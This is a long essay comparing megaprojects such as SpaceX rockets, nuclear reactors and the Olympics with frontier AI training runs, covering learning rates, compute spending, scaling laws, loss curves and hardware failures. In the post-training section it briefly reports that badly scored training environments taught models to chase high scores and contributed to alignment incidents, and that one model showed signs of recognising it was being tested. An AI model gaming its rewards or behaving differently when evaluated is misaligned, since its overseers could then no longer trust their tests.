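Ansar and Flyvbjerg summarise this as ten times cheaper and twice as fast. "Twice as fast" is generous, since 82.3 months is 1.7 times 49.2, and "ten times cheaper" depends on the comparison. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket carries a kilogram to low orbit for $1,400, which is 44 times cheaper than the Space Shuttle but only four times cheaper than the Saturn V of the 1960s. The most informative comparison is for a single rocket, the Falcon 9, which SpaceX developed for about $390 million, including some spending on its predecessor. NASA estimated that developing the rocket itself would have cost the agency between $1.7 billion and $4 billion.

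The two organisations' schedule overruns showed no statistically significant difference. SpaceX worked faster but was about as bad at predicting when it would finish.

The result on cost overruns is much weaker than it looks. Ansar and Flyvbjerg measured NASA's overruns from its own estimate when it decided to go ahead, but had to measure SpaceX's from the price it bid for a contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the customer pays the agreed price whatever the company spends, so SpaceX could have spent double its own estimate on a mission and the customer would still have recorded almost no overrun. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that the baselines favour SpaceX, but argue that it couldn't have charged a tenth of its true costs and stayed solvent. That is a good defence of the claim that SpaceX is cheaper, but it doesn't show that SpaceX kept to its own budgets.

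The missions differ too. NASA's include Mars Observer, a planetary probe with eight scientific instruments that cost over $1.3 billion and lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. A company can repeatedly carry satellites and supplies into Earth orbit, but the first study of a planet with new instruments has to be partly bespoke. The paper also doesn't fully explain why its SpaceX sample is small. Ansar and Flyvbjerg write that SpaceX had flown many fewer missions than NASA, yet they count 137 launches of its Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy rockets. They drew much of their SpaceX data from NASA's records, so the sample may over-represent flights that NASA paid for.

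Ansar and Flyvbjerg also write that SpaceX "owes its very existence" to NASA's contracts and revenues. In the mid-2000s NASA began using fixed-price contracts instead of reimbursing whatever a supplier spent, which gave suppliers a strong reason to cut costs. SpaceX could also draw on four decades of rocket engineering, much of it NASA's. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a different design strategy from the effects of a different type of contract and a later start.

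The Space Shuttle doesn't fit the theory easily. It was largely reusable and flew 135 times, which looks like repetition, but the programme cost $221 billion in 2012 prices, or about $1.6 billion a flight. Ansar and Flyvbjerg class it as a one-off because NASA couldn't update its design. If they are right, flying the same vehicle repeatedly isn't enough to make a programme modular. The Falcon 9, by contrast, had major upgrades in 2013, 2015 and 2018 while it was in service.

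### What Starship adds

Ansar and Flyvbjerg finished their paper soon after a prototype of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, landed successfully, and they judged the company close to returning people to the Moon. Five years later SpaceX was still testing the rocket. In May 2026 it launched a redesigned version for the first time. One of the booster's 33 engines shut down early and others failed on the way back (Spaceflight Now, *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch*, 2026). The next test, in July, released 20 satellites in space, though the booster exploded when it hit the water. Cameron and Kovac (2026), in *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*, called it the second success in a row "after years of botched tests". In November the launch pad's arms caught a Starship returning from orbit for the first time, but the booster had exploded shortly after liftoff (PBS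 News, *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit and is captured by launch pad arms*, 2026).

This record supports the claim that a company can get a very hard technology to work through repeated trials, if it can withstand the early failures. It also suggests that experience doesn't carry over easily to a new design. SpaceX had landed its hundredth Falcon booster by the end of 2021 and still had years of failures ahead with Starship. Falcon kept flying during those years, and in the first five months of 2026 SpaceX launched 50 missions for its Starlink internet satellites alone.

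Starship's effect on costs is still uncertain. CBS News' *SpaceX launches milestone Starship flight to demonstrate full reusability of orbit-class rocket* explains that SpaceX designed it for full reuse to make launches cheaper. The savings depend on both stages coming back intact.

### Why nuclear power got more expensive

France built 58 reactors at 19 sites, with standard designs and strong state support. Yet according to *Can nuclear energy contribute to the energy transition?* (2024), construction costs rose from about 5,000 francs per kilowatt to almost double that by the 1990s, whereas Wright's law would predict large savings. Fifty-eight reactors are nearly six doublings, so costs rose roughly 12% with each one. *The consequences of high SMR operating costs in electricity markets* (2026) describes similar escalation in the United States and cites energy researcher Arnulf Grubler's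 term for it, "negative learning by doing".

The French state utility kept each reactor design standard only for a time before moving to a larger one. The last, a 1,500-megawatt design called the N4, went worst. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, reports that the four N4 reactors took between 11 and 16 years to build. Construction of the fourth began in April 1991, nine years before the first entered commercial service, so any lessons from operating the first came too late for the other three.

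Each N4 reactor took less time to build than the one before, from 16.4 years down to 11.1. This may reflect learning, but problems common to all four could have produced the same pattern by delaying them until about 2000. Construction starts were spread over seven years, while all four reactors entered service within two years of one another.

American regulators also tightened safety requirements after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and Locatelli cites research that identifies the changing rules as a cause of higher costs. "Negative learning" may be the wrong name for some of this increase, because builders may have improved while the work became harder, and cost per kilowatt doesn't account for a plant's safety. Rules can't explain all of the increase, however. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) finds that labour productivity in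 nuclear construction fell both in the boom of the 1970s and 1980s and in recent projects, and also identifies rework and rising indirect costs as causes.

Some countries have done better. South Korea consistently built its standard 1,000-megawatt plant in five to six years, using an established supply chain and almost identical designs. At Barakah in the United Arab Emirates, Locatelli reports that the fourth of four reactors was costing 20–25% less than the first. That implies a learning rate of 11–13%, although part of the saving came from sharing a site. *Can They Compete?* (2024) gives learning rates of 2–15% for nuclear power, along with negative rates found by other researchers. Reactors can evidently benefit from repetition, but their learning rate seems to be lower than that of solar panels even when projects go well.

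Making parts in factories has not solved the problem so far. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor so that workers could assemble factory-made sections on site. American utilities ordered four, two at V. C. Summer in South Carolina and two at Vogtle in Georgia. Flyvbjerg describes delays in fabrication, builders who had lost their expertise after decades without new orders, and costs that drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy in 2017. The owners of V. C. Summer abandoned their two reactors half-built. Locatelli suggests that later units might still bring savings. He also cites an estimate that a first modular design costs 50–60% more to engineer than a conventional one, which makes sense only if many copies follow.

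### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors are the nuclear industry's attempt to get those copies. They produce up to about 300 megawatts each, and their developers hope to build most of each one in a factory. But small plants usually cost more per unit of output. A common engineering rule of thumb is that cost rises with the 0.6 power of size. By that rule, a 300-megawatt reactor costs 1.74 times as much per kilowatt as a 1,200-megawatt one.

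Wright's law then gives the number of small reactors needed to make up the difference. At a learning rate of 20%, the sixth unit is as cheap per kilowatt as the first large reactor. At 10% it takes about 40 units, and at 5% about 1,800. Simpler designs and factory work could lower the starting cost, and the large reactors might get cheaper too. Still, whether small reactors make economic sense depends heavily on their learning rate, which nobody has measured yet.

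NuScale, an American developer, planned to build six 77-megawatt reactors in Idaho for a Utah-based group of utilities. In January 2023 the estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, or about $20,000 per kilowatt, and the target price of the electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Too few utilities signed up, and the partners cancelled the project that November, before construction started. It therefore provides no evidence about learning on site, but it does show that someone has to pay for the expensive early units before later ones can become cheaper.

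In May 2025 Ontario approved four 300-megawatt reactors at its Darlington site for C$20.9 billion. The first reactor accounts for C$6.1 billion and works shared by all four for another C$1.6 billion, which leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28% less than the first. Wright's law gives almost the same saving at a learning rate of 20%. To meet the budget, the reactor builders would have to learn as fast as Wright's aircraft makers, and faster than the builders at Barakah. That could happen, but *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) cautions that costs may rise at first, and that learning curves hold only for technologies already on the market. The plan was to finish the first reactor in 2030, so the real learning rate won't be known for years.

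### When repetition pays

The number of units matters most when learning is slow. At a 5% learning rate, even the hundredth unit costs 71% as much as the first, and the savings may not cover the extra expense of a modular design. A short series can still be worthwhile if its owner wants a spare or an early result, but it won't reduce costs much.

Units also have to finish soon enough for builders to use what they learn. A utility that starts one reactor a year, and takes eight years to build each one, will have eight under way before it completes any. SpaceX's engineers saw each failure of their first rocket, the Falcon 1, before they launched again. It failed in 2006, 2007 and 2008, and reached orbit on its fourth flight later in 2008.

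For repetition to help, feedback also has to reach the people who do the next job. *Do projects learn across space and time?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2026) found that all 23 Olympic Games it studied between 1960 and 2024 went over budget, with no sustained improvement. The Games repeat much the same events, but each time a new committee organises them in a new city and then disbands. Organisers have improved such things as security and crowd management, yet Rio de Janeiro in 2016 had transport failures much like Atlanta's 20 years earlier. Overrun is an imperfect measure of learning, because a host could spend less than earlier hosts and still exceed an even lower budget, but 64 years without sustained improvement is still striking.

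Work that depends on the site sets a limit on savings. If a share s of the first unit's cost is for such work and never falls, the formula becomes

cost(n) = cost(1) × [s + (1 − s) × n^(−b)].

At a 20% learning rate and with a tenth of the cost tied to the site, ten doublings of cumulative output cut unit cost to about 20% of the first unit's. With half the cost tied to the site, unit cost falls only to 55%. Google ran into this problem when it tried to lay broadband cables under American cities, where conditions underground differed from street to street. It stopped digging in 2016 and looked for wireless alternatives. Builders can sometimes reduce the share of cost tied to the site. Madrid gave its new metro stations a common modular design, and Saïd Business School reports that the extension beat industry averages on cost and completion time.

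Finally, the design has to stay stable enough for old lessons to apply. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) cautions that any formula for a technology's costs is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially. Builders don't have to freeze the whole design, and the Shuttle suggests that they shouldn't. SpaceX kept improving the Falcon 9 without losing the benefit of earlier flights, but it changed so much with Starship that it had to relearn how to fly and land. Builders who must make each product better than the last, as frontier AI developers must, can't avoid change, so the value of their past experience depends on how much of the old design survives.

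## What is repeated and what is new in each frontier training run?

Developers reuse most of their software and much of their data from one frontier model to the next, and some probably reuse the trained weights as well. But they have to choose the settings again for each large run, and they find out what the model can do only after training it.

### Experiments take most of the compute

Suppose a researcher preparing for a new model has an idea for a better way to filter web pages. She trains two small models that differ only in the filter and compares their losses on text that neither was trained on. She reuses the training program and the held-out text from last time, so only the filter is new. If it doesn't help, she has lost a little computing time, and her colleagues can continue their own experiments.

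Such experiments and other preparatory work together cost far more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the final runs' share of spending at three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D compute | Share on final training runs |
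|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data (AI-written text used to train other models), models they never released, and other research.

MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents give their total spending on research compute. Denain and Wu had to estimate what the final runs cost. They took the compute of the models each company released, shifting the period by one quarter because companies pay for a model some months before it comes out, and converted it to dollars:

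cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its theoretical peak speed that a chip achieves. The peak here is usually 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations to estimate the likely spread. They used the same price and utilisation for every model within a draw, so errors in these values don't cancel out across models.

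The error bars are wide. Much of MiniMax's figure depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo from the final runs but not from total spending. They also give two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix, and halving the utilisation doubles the cost. The estimates support the claim that final runs took a minority of the money at all three companies, but they are too uncertain to rank the companies. Chips sit idle more during experiments, so the final runs' share of computation is probably higher than their share of spending.

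Better data may come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a set of measurements for tracking AI development (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how Anthropic allocates its compute, and the company expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down. A series of these snapshots could reveal a trend. If experience carried over well from one model to the next, each generation might need less exploration relative to its final run.

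A solar developer spends most of its money on copies of a known design. These AI companies spent most of their compute budgets finding out what to build, as firms do when they develop new products. A company behind the frontier should be able to skip some of that search by copying what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

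The scaling laws that developers fit to small runs commonly take this form:

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the resulting loss. L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, a·C^(−b), is the reducible loss, and b determines how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

Suppose, with invented constants, that the irreducible loss L₀ is 1.7, the reducible loss is 0.6 at 10²² FLOP, and the exponent b is 0.05. At 10²⁶ FLOP, compute is 10,000 times greater, so the reducible loss is 0.6 × 10,000^(−0.05), or about 0.38, and the total loss is about 2.08.

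| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.755 | 2.455 |
| 10²¹ | 0.673 | 2.373 |
| 10²² | 0.600 | 2.300 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.477 | 2.177 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.379 | 2.079 |

A developer would train models at the first three sizes, fit the curve, and use it to predict the loss in the last row before paying for that run. With these constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss, so halving that loss would take about a million times as much compute.

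The formula looks like Wright's law with a floor added, but it relates loss to the size of a single run, while Wright's law relates cost to the number of units already built. A company that trained the same model 20 times would move far along Wright's curve but stay at one point on the scaling curve. An accurate forecast of loss therefore means that large runs behave like small ones, not that the company learns from repetition. Making such a forecast is closer to testing a scale model in a wind tunnel than to building the same aircraft again.

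Extrapolation can also go wrong in ways that the small runs don't reveal. Suppose the developer instead fits the table's first three rows with an L₀ of 1.5 and a b of 0.0385. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² FLOP, this curve never differs from the original by more than about 0.001, which is hard to detect. At 10²⁶ FLOP it gives a loss of 2.061, which differs from the original by 0.018. Making up that difference on the original curve would take about 2.6 times as much compute.

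Real results fit the formula less closely than invented ones. Under the formula, each tenfold step should lower the loss by a fixed fraction of the previous decrease. In Magic's series of runs, the decreases were 0.024, 0.020 and 0.008, so the second was 83% of the first, but the third was only 40% of the second. Magic's steps were only roughly tenfold, which may explain part of the difference between these fractions.

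Predicting what a model can do from its loss is even harder. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to forecast the scores of two larger ones on eight standard tests. The forecasts were within two percentage points on four tests, but missed by an average of 6.9 points on the other four, where scores also fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints. The larger of the two models had 13 billion weights and was trained on 5 trillion tokens. This took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 250 times less than a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

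### The recipe

Before the large run, developers fix the network's architecture and size, the mixture of data, and settings such as how strongly each error changes the weights. The same amount of compute can train models of different sizes. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could train about 530 billion weights on 32 trillion tokens (60 tokens per weight) or about 370 billion weights on 45 trillion tokens (120 per weight). The smaller model is cheaper to run for customers, so the choice depends on business plans as well as on loss.

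Most of a training recipe usually comes from the previous one. Microsoft AI (2026), in its report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, describes a simple approach to pretraining in which engineers used experiments to improve the architecture and data step by step. Engineers can reuse the forecasting method when the recipe changes, but even a modest change means fitting the scaling curve again to get a new forecast, because the old constants were fitted to the old recipe.

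New training recipes have recently produced much of the progress that people attribute to bigger runs. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many used far less compute. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he says now account for most of the growth in capability. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, because companies also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

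"Most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, notes that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He also guesses that the improvements of 2026 were worth about as much as tripling the compute. In the invented example, a threefold gain in efficiency would lower the loss at 10²⁶ FLOP from 2.079 to 2.058 without extra chips.

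Kaplan's disclosure is evidence against likening each frontier run to a megaproject of unprecedented size. Many of the runs are no larger than ones companies have already done, but their designs are new.

### Pretraining and its checkpoints

Pretraining repeats one short procedure a huge number of times. The model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A model trained on 32 trillion tokens, in batches of 10 million, goes through this procedure about 3.2 million times.

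Training is highly repetitive, but each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A developer can split the work of each step among thousands of chips but must run the steps in order, whereas a crew at a solar farm can install panels in any order, or several at once.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. If a machine breaks down or the loss suddenly rises, engineers can go back to the last good checkpoint instead of starting again. A checkpoint is also a complete model that people can test.

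This makes an unfinished training run more useful than an unfinished nuclear plant. Half a nuclear plant produces no power and half a solar farm produces half, while half a training run produces a complete but somewhat weaker model. In the invented example, a run that uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP reaches a loss of 2.092, compared with 2.079 for one that uses twice as much. (Stopping the larger run halfway would give a slightly worse loss than 2.092, because developers usually reduce the size of the adjustments towards the end of a run.) The owner of half a solar farm can buy the other half from anyone and add the outputs together, but a developer can't get the stronger model by adding two weaker ones together.

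Companies can also reuse weights through continued pretraining, in which they train an existing checkpoint further on new data. Nesov, an outsider, guesses from the published losses that both OpenAI and Anthropic do this, and that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 trained for longer rather than a model trained from scratch. If he is right, some models that look like new projects are extensions of old ones.

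### Post-training and testing

Developers reuse much of their post-training work from one model to the next. For reinforcement learning, they build environments, which are tasks with a way of scoring the result, such as a broken program with tests that a correct repair should pass. Anthropic has thousands of these, according to 机器之心. An environment made for one model can usually be used for the next, but new models also need harder tasks, because a model has nothing left to learn from a task it always completes successfully.

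The environments resemble modules in that a team can write one without knowing much about the others, and add or remove it at will. But they all change the same set of weights, so a bad environment can teach a model to chase high scores in unrelated tasks, whereas a broken panel in a solar farm lowers only its own output. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a single careless scoring rule can amplify bad behaviour across the whole model, and that damaged environments contributed to some recent alignment incidents.

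The effect of post-training also depends on the base model. Anthropic post-trained four base models of different sizes in the same batch, then scored them for misaligned behaviour in an automated audit, where lower is better. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats the result as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested. Conversely, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a study of thousands of public models, found that two teams with the same compute budget can end up with very different capabilities because of what they do after pretraining.

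Developers can reuse their test questions and the software that runs them, although Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that many benchmarks have become obsolete. Earlier test results don't carry over, because further training may change any of a model's behaviours. A careful developer therefore has to test the whole model again, whereas an engineer who replaces a computer's disk drive can test just the drive and its connections and trust that the rest works as before.

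### The published loss curves

In late 2026, outsiders first got good data on how regular a series of frontier runs is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published less than two weeks later, was a reply that gave Anthropic's losses and some objections to using loss as a limit.

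OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had held back from training. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), so it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, so it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 47%.

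The losses fell over time at both companies, but not smoothly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's 13 models for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They fitted two straight lines to the losses, and the lines meet in February 2026. Before that date the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line to November would have given a loss about 0.10 too high, an error larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

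The loss fell unevenly in the slow period too, by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only about 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released two years later. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training.

The losses of Anthropic's models also fell in steps. They fell by an average of 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but stayed at 0.279 for three Sonnet models in a row. The loss then fell by 0.013 between Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2, from 0.250 to 0.237. Anthropic's best internal model, from November, has a loss of 0.225. Including it, the average fall since April is about 0.043 a year, but this mixes release dates with the date of an unreleased model.

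The companies may still have expected these results. Both published curves plot loss against date, while a scaling law relates loss to compute. A company that doubled its compute and improved its recipe in the same month might have predicted a sudden fall in loss exactly. Raschka wishes that OpenAI had plotted the same losses against training FLOP, which would let readers check how well a scaling law fits. Testing the companies' forecasts would also require the losses they predicted before each run.

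The measurements also have problems. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the average loss per token depends on token length. OpenAI also had only a small amount of held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses can't be compared, because each company uses its own data and units.

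More basically, pretraining loss doesn't reflect post-training. The table lists some of the published losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 gives the values for both companies.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
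| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 does and yet scores 12 points lower. The three Sonnets gained 10.5 points between them with no change in loss. (Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with the public ones, so comparisons between the companies favour Claude.)

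The reverse also happened in 2026. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster, but METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores. So a regular loss curve would make a run's pretraining predictable, but not the finished model, which is what the company is paying for.

### Chip, experiment, run and generation

Whether training counts as modular depends on which unit we look at. The table applies the usual tests of modularity to four candidates.

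| Unit | How many are there? | Can one change or fail without the rest? | What does half the number, or half of one, give? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Yes as equipment; not during a run | The same model, later |
| Experiment | Many, mostly small | Mostly yes | Some of the findings |
| Training run | A few a year | No | A weaker whole model |
| Model generation | Fewer still | Partly | All the models released so far |

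Chips most easily count as modular because they are nearly identical and a technician can replace a faulty one. Within a run, however, they have to exchange results at every step, so a slow chip holds up the others. Halving the number of chips would also roughly double the training time rather than produce half a model. A run that takes 29 days on 100,000 chips would take about 58 days on 50,000.

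Small experiments have most of the advantages that helped the Nepal schools. They are cheap and quick, they can run in parallel, and each produces something useful as soon as it ends. But they produce information for designing the large run, and that information is valuable only if it holds at a larger scale.

The training run itself fails the test. Its product is a single network, and the weights that help a model write French also help it write code, so an engineer can't replace the part that does arithmetic badly with a better one. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the network's weights. Even in these models, each expert depends heavily on the rest of the network, because developers normally train the experts together, along with the layers they share and the component that chooses between them.

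Pachocki writes that although AI development may look like ordinary software, with separate techniques for separate abilities, those techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, which is also harder to interpret. The process is the same every time, and its product is highly integrated.

### Modular, one-off or a platform

Frontier training resembles a modular project in that developers can test and revise much of their work in small steps, but this doesn't make the final product modular. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, 77–90% of spending on research compute went to something other than final runs, and much of that work consists of small, repeatable trials. Developers can cheaply test nearly every element of a recipe before they commit to it, go back to a checkpoint when something breaks, and add reinforcement-learning environments one at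 a time. Few builders of dams or reactors can work this way. Aircraft designers also run thousands of tests, however, and a new airliner is still a risky project.

Each frontier run can be seen as a one-off because a company that wants a better model than anyone has made must use some combination of size, data and methods that nobody has tried. It makes few such attempts, and the parts of the result can't be fixed separately. OpenAI's break in trend fits this view. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) attributes it to two years of research that came to fruition all at once in a model known as Spud, after OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining. Progress in sudden jumps like this looks more like a series of separate projects than a production line. gw's account is a conjecture from public information, though gw calls it the explanation to beat.

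However, unlike a bespoke dam or reactor, a training run doesn't depend on local geology, takes months rather than a decade, and uses software that the company has run many times before. If a run goes badly, the developer can often change something and start again on the same chips. Even in gw's account, OpenAI moves from Spud to GPT-6.2 in five or six months, far quicker than France could apply what it learned from one reactor to the next.

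The idea of a platform fits the series of runs best. The three Sonnets with equal losses look like three products built on one base, and GPT-4o and o1 look like two built on another. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 also have the same loss as each other, 0.250. Anthropic puts four base models through post-training together, as Gawer and Cusumano would expect of a company with an internal platform. The shared assets include code, data, environments, tests, and sometimes the weights.

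Equal losses are only indirect evidence of a shared base. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also have similar losses, about 0.91 and 0.904, but their different tokenizers suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4o from scratch. GPT-4o may have been much cheaper to run, which wouldn't show up in a loss curve.

Companies also replace their platforms eventually. Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in OpenAI's pretraining to GPT-5.3, after almost three years with little change. When a company replaces its base model, it keeps its code and its staff's experience, but it has to fit new curves, adapt its post-training and repeat its tests. SpaceX was in a similar position when it moved from Falcon to Starship. We should therefore expect updates on an existing base to be more predictable than the first model on a new one. Both are called "training runs", and outsiders often can't tell from a version number which kind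 produced a model.

These judgements rest on indirect evidence. Denain and Wu measured spending, and OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss, but neither spending nor loss measures modularity. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' 23 types of project did not include AI training. One possible measure, based on McNerney's model of technological improvement, is how many other parts of the recipe engineers have to adjust when they change one part. Developers could count this from their own records. They could also compare the loss and test scores they predicted when they approved each run with the actual results, separately for new bases and for updates. The differences would be the nearest equivalent to the cost overruns in Flyvbjerg's data.

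## How often do frontier training runs fail, slip or disappoint?

A training run can break down, finish late, produce a weaker model than its developer forecast, or produce a model that fails its safety tests. These should be counted separately, because a run can have one problem without the others. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds when it was at most weeks from release, although it was more capable than the company's earlier models. Nobody outside the companies knows how often each problem happens at the frontier, but much is known about how they happen.

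### Why large runs break down

The chips in a training run work in lockstep, so one failed machine stops the whole job. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Foreman (2026) calculates that if each machine fails about once a year, a job on 16,000 machines fails about 44 times a day.

The best-known record of failures is still from 2024, for Meta's Llama 3. By Foreman's figures, Meta trained the largest version on about 16,000 chips for 54 days and had 419 failures, or one every three hours. That is fewer than 44 a day because a server usually holds eight chips, so 16,000 chips means about 2,000 machines. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, or about 1,400 times in 29 days.

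Frequent, independent faults are easy to plan for. If the 1,400 faults are independent, their number will typically vary by about 37, or less than 3%, between runs like this one. A developer who knows the fault rate can budget for the lost time.

Recovery from failures has also improved a lot. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on about 1,000 chips for two months, staff had to restart the run by hand 35 times. With Llama 3, software handled 99% of the failures, leaving about four for people. Per chip per day, people had to step in roughly a hundredth as often as with OPT-175B. Newer hardware may explain some of that, but keeping machines running is much the same job in every run, and companies seem to learn it well.

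### What a restart costs

To restart a run, engineers load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved. The checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer's running statistics, which take up about twice as much space as the weights, and the run's exact position in the data. At Argonne, a checkpoint for a model with 20 billion weights is 232 gigabytes. Saving it stops training for 23.6 seconds, and loading it takes about a minute.

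Saving too often wastes time on pauses, and saving too rarely means losing more work in each crash. A standard approximation for the share of time lost is

share lost ≈ s/T + T/(2M) + r/M,

where s is the pause for each save, T is the time between saves, M is the average time between failures and r is the time to restart. On average a crash comes halfway between two saves, hence T/(2M). The loss is smallest when T = √(2sM).

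Engineers can shorten the pause by copying the checkpoint to memory and writing it to disk in the background. At Argonne, this cuts the pause to 5.4 seconds, though a first attempt overloaded the network and crashed the job. The table uses Argonne's times, with one minute for each restart.

| Chips | Time between failures | Pause per save | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3 hours | 23.6 s | 12 min | 7% |
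| 16,000 | 3 hours | 5.4 s | 6 min | 4% |
| 100,000 | 30 min | 23.6 s | 5 min | 20% |
| 100,000 | 30 min | 5.4 s | 2 min | 11% |

A one-minute restart is optimistic, since the software also has to notice the fault and find a spare machine. If each restart took five minutes, the loss in the last row would rise from 11% to 24%. At $2 per chip-hour, running 100,000 chips for 29 days costs about $140 million, so the extra loss would cost roughly $18 million. Frontier developers have different models and faster storage, and their losses could be well below these.

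Some faults are hard to notice. In May 2026, one of Argonne's jobs stopped producing output after its 37th step, without any error message. A monitoring program waited 30 minutes, killed the job, replaced one machine on a guess and restarted the run within seconds. A 30-minute stall on 100,000 chips would cost about $100,000.

### When the training itself goes wrong

The loss sometimes jumps even when every machine works. A strange batch of data or overly large adjustments to the weights can cause such a spike. Many spikes fade on their own. After a bad one, engineers go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip some data or make smaller adjustments. Foreman lists frequent spikes in the training of BLOOM-176B, and spikes in GLM-130B that got worse as the run went on.

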